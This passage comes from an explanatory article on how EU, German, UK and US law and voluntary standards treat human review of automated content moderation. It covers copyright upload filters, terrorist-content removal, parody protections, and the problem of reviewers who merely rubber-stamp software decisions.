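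If a platform does use technical measures, Article 5(3) requires safeguards, "in particular through human oversight and verification", to avoid removing material that is not terrorist content. Since the purpose is to prevent mistakes, checking doubtful posts before removal is the most natural way to comply. But the text doesn't require a person to verify every match, so a platform could argue that prompt checks after removal are enough for copies of a known propaganda video.

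The regulation also excludes material shared for artistic, journalistic or educational purposes or to counter terrorism, as well as polemical views in public debate. Someone has to assess the true purpose of the post. The cartoon of the Taliban on a car crusher should easily qualify for the exclusion.

A platform that receives a formal removal order must take the post down within one hour. The authority that issued the order has already decided that the post is terrorist content. The platform must keep a copy for six months so that it can restore the post if a challenge succeeds.

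### Copyright filters and the Polish challenge

Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive requires large video and music platforms to make their best efforts to keep out works that rightsholders have identified. They usually do this by checking uploads against a matching bank. This kind of filter can recognise a song in a video but cannot determine whether the video is a parody of it.

The directive protects parody in two ways. Under Article 17(7), the measures must not block lawful uploads, including quotation, criticism and parody. Article 17(9) gives users a complaint procedure and requires human review of decisions to block or remove their uploads. This review requirement applies after the platform has acted, and it is clearer than the DSA's reference to supervision.

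Poland asked the CJEU to strike down the filtering duty, arguing that algorithms would block lawful posts before anyone saw them. In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court dismissed the challenge but limited the kinds of filter that platforms may use. A filter that might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads, and could therefore block lawful ones, would violate freedom of expression. The Court added that platforms cannot be required to block a post if they would have to make their own legal assessment to know it was unlawful.

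According to the digital rights group Communia, a filter must therefore be able to recognise lawful content and must not block it automatically. Human review after a complaint remains necessary, but it doesn't excuse a filter that routinely blocks parody. The Court did not set an acceptable error rate, so it is still unclear how many mistakes an "adequate" filter may make.

### Germany's rule for short clips and parody

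Germany's law on copyright and upload platforms presumes that certain uploads are lawful. Platforms must leave these uploads online until someone has dealt with a complaint from the rightsholder. The law took effect on 1 August 2021, according to the German federal government.

Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Germany attempts to square the circle in its implementation of Article 17* (2021) lists three conditions that an upload must meet. It must use less than half of another person's work, combine that material with other content, and be either a minor use or one that the user has flagged as legally permitted. Reasons for flagging an upload include parody, caricature, pastiche and quotation. Pictures are exempt from the one-half limit because a meme normally needs the whole image.

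A minor use is non-commercial or earns only insignificant income. In the English wording given by ECSA, a European composers' association, the limits are 15 seconds of film, 15 seconds of a soundtrack, 160 characters of text and 125 kilobytes of an image. The platform still has to pay for these uses.

Suppose a rightsholder has asked a platform to block a three-minute song. A user makes a video of home-made pictures that mock a minister, with part of the song as the soundtrack, and earns nothing from it.

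| Part of the song used | Flagged as parody? | What happens at upload |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | Not needed | The video stays online as a minor use |
| 40 seconds | Yes | The video stays online |
| 40 seconds | No | The platform may block it |
| 100 seconds | Yes | The platform may block it, because it uses more than half of the song |

Before blocking an upload that is too long to be a minor use, the platform must tell the user about the request and let them flag the upload. If the video is already online when the request arrives, the user has 48 hours to respond, and the video stays up in the meantime. A user who repeatedly flags uploads wrongly temporarily loses the option to flag. The 100-second video may still be a lawful parody, but its author has to complain after the block.

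A rightsholder who thinks the presumption is wrong can also complain. The platform must hear both sides, and an impartial person must decide within a week. The law therefore requires a person to review a flagged parody before the platform acts on it.

A trusted rightsholder can reverse this order. Someone working for the rightsholder must first check the upload, and the rightsholder must then declare that the presumption of lawfulness is wrong and that leaving the upload online would significantly harm the work's commercial value. This might apply to a key scene from a new film that somebody has falsely flagged as parody. The platform must then block the upload immediately, until it has decided the complaint. The person who checks the upload before the block therefore represents one side of the dispute.

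There is also an exception for films and live broadcasts, including sport. If the rightsholder asks, the protection for short and flagged clips does not apply until the first showing is over, because a football match, for example, loses most of its value once it ends.

Software can apply most of the German rule without judging whether an upload is a parody, by measuring the clip's length, checking the file size and seeing whether the user has flagged the upload as legally permitted. The limits are somewhat arbitrary, since a 16-second clip is no more likely to be unlawful than a 15-second one. A dishonest user can also keep an infringing video online for several days by flagging it.

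### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 expressly allows human moderators, software or both together to judge whether a post is illegal. Ofcom, the communications regulator, recommends measures in its codes of practice. A platform that follows these measures counts as complying with the related duties, but it may protect users in other ways.

Ofcom's first codes on illegal content, in force since March 2025, do not require a person to decide every case. They recommend that large or risky services give their moderators proper training and resources, taking into account the languages their UK users speak. For software that looks for copies of known child abuse images, they recommend that people review a proportion of the matches, based on how accurate the software is and how likely false matches are. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed more automated detection,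 including of terrorist material and of intimate images shared without consent.

The Act requires platforms to handle complaints and to restore posts they wrongly removed as illegal, but it lets them choose whether people or software do this work. Data protection law also gives people a right to human intervention after significant decisions made solely by automated means, which could help someone who has lost an important account.

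US federal law does not generally require a person to review a post before or after a platform removes it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over users' posts and over removals made in good faith. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects many of a platform's choices about which posts to show, so Congress would face constitutional objections if it tried to control those choices.

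The main recent duty comes from the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act doesn't require a person to check the request first. It also protects platforms that remove a lawful image in good faith, so they face more legal risk from leaving a doubtful image up than from taking it down.

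### Voluntary standards and nominal review

Civil society groups ask for more human involvement than most of these laws require. The Santa Clara Principles, a voluntary standard that a coalition of such groups revised in 2021, call for appeals to be reviewed by a person or panel not involved in the original decision. They also say that companies should automate moderation only when they have "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy" of the process. That confidence must rest on evidence about how the whole system performs, so a model's score of 0.99 on one post would not be enough.

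EFF built on these principles in eight recommendations in 2026. It wants automation to help human moderators, not replace them, and wants people to decide appeals promptly after users have had a chance to supply context. It says companies should disclose when and how they use automation, and regularly audit it for bias, especially in conflict zones and in languages with little training data. They should also audit outside vendors and publish assessments of how their decisions affect human rights. The last two recommendations are that governments should not make automated moderation compulsory or dictate technical choices to favour particular speech.

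Neither standard is legally binding. Having a person decide every appeal may also be less valuable than it sounds. Griffin and Stallman object that overworked moderators would just approve the software's decisions, partly because of automation bias. They add that the DSA contains almost no rules on moderators' pay or working conditions. A human review requirement could therefore create many more moderation jobs, which already leave people too little time to think.

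Reviewing 100,000 complaints would take about 500 hours at 18 seconds each, roughly the average in the Snapchat experiment, and more than 8,300 hours at five minutes each. A platform that must review every complaint therefore has a strong financial reason to choose the shorter review. If it chooses the longer one without hiring enough people, a removed protest video may not be restored until after the protest is over. Germany's one-week limit prevents the longest delays, but it also gives a short-staffed platform another reason to rush reviews.

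A regulator could check whether reviewers are really deciding by requiring platforms to mix deliberately wrong draft decisions into their ordinary work and report how many the reviewers reject. The test drafts should include wrong decisions about satire and quoted slurs as well as obvious mistakes, and the platform should correct them before they affect any user. If reviewers reject only five of 100 wrong drafts, the model is in practice making the decisions, even though a person reviews every one.
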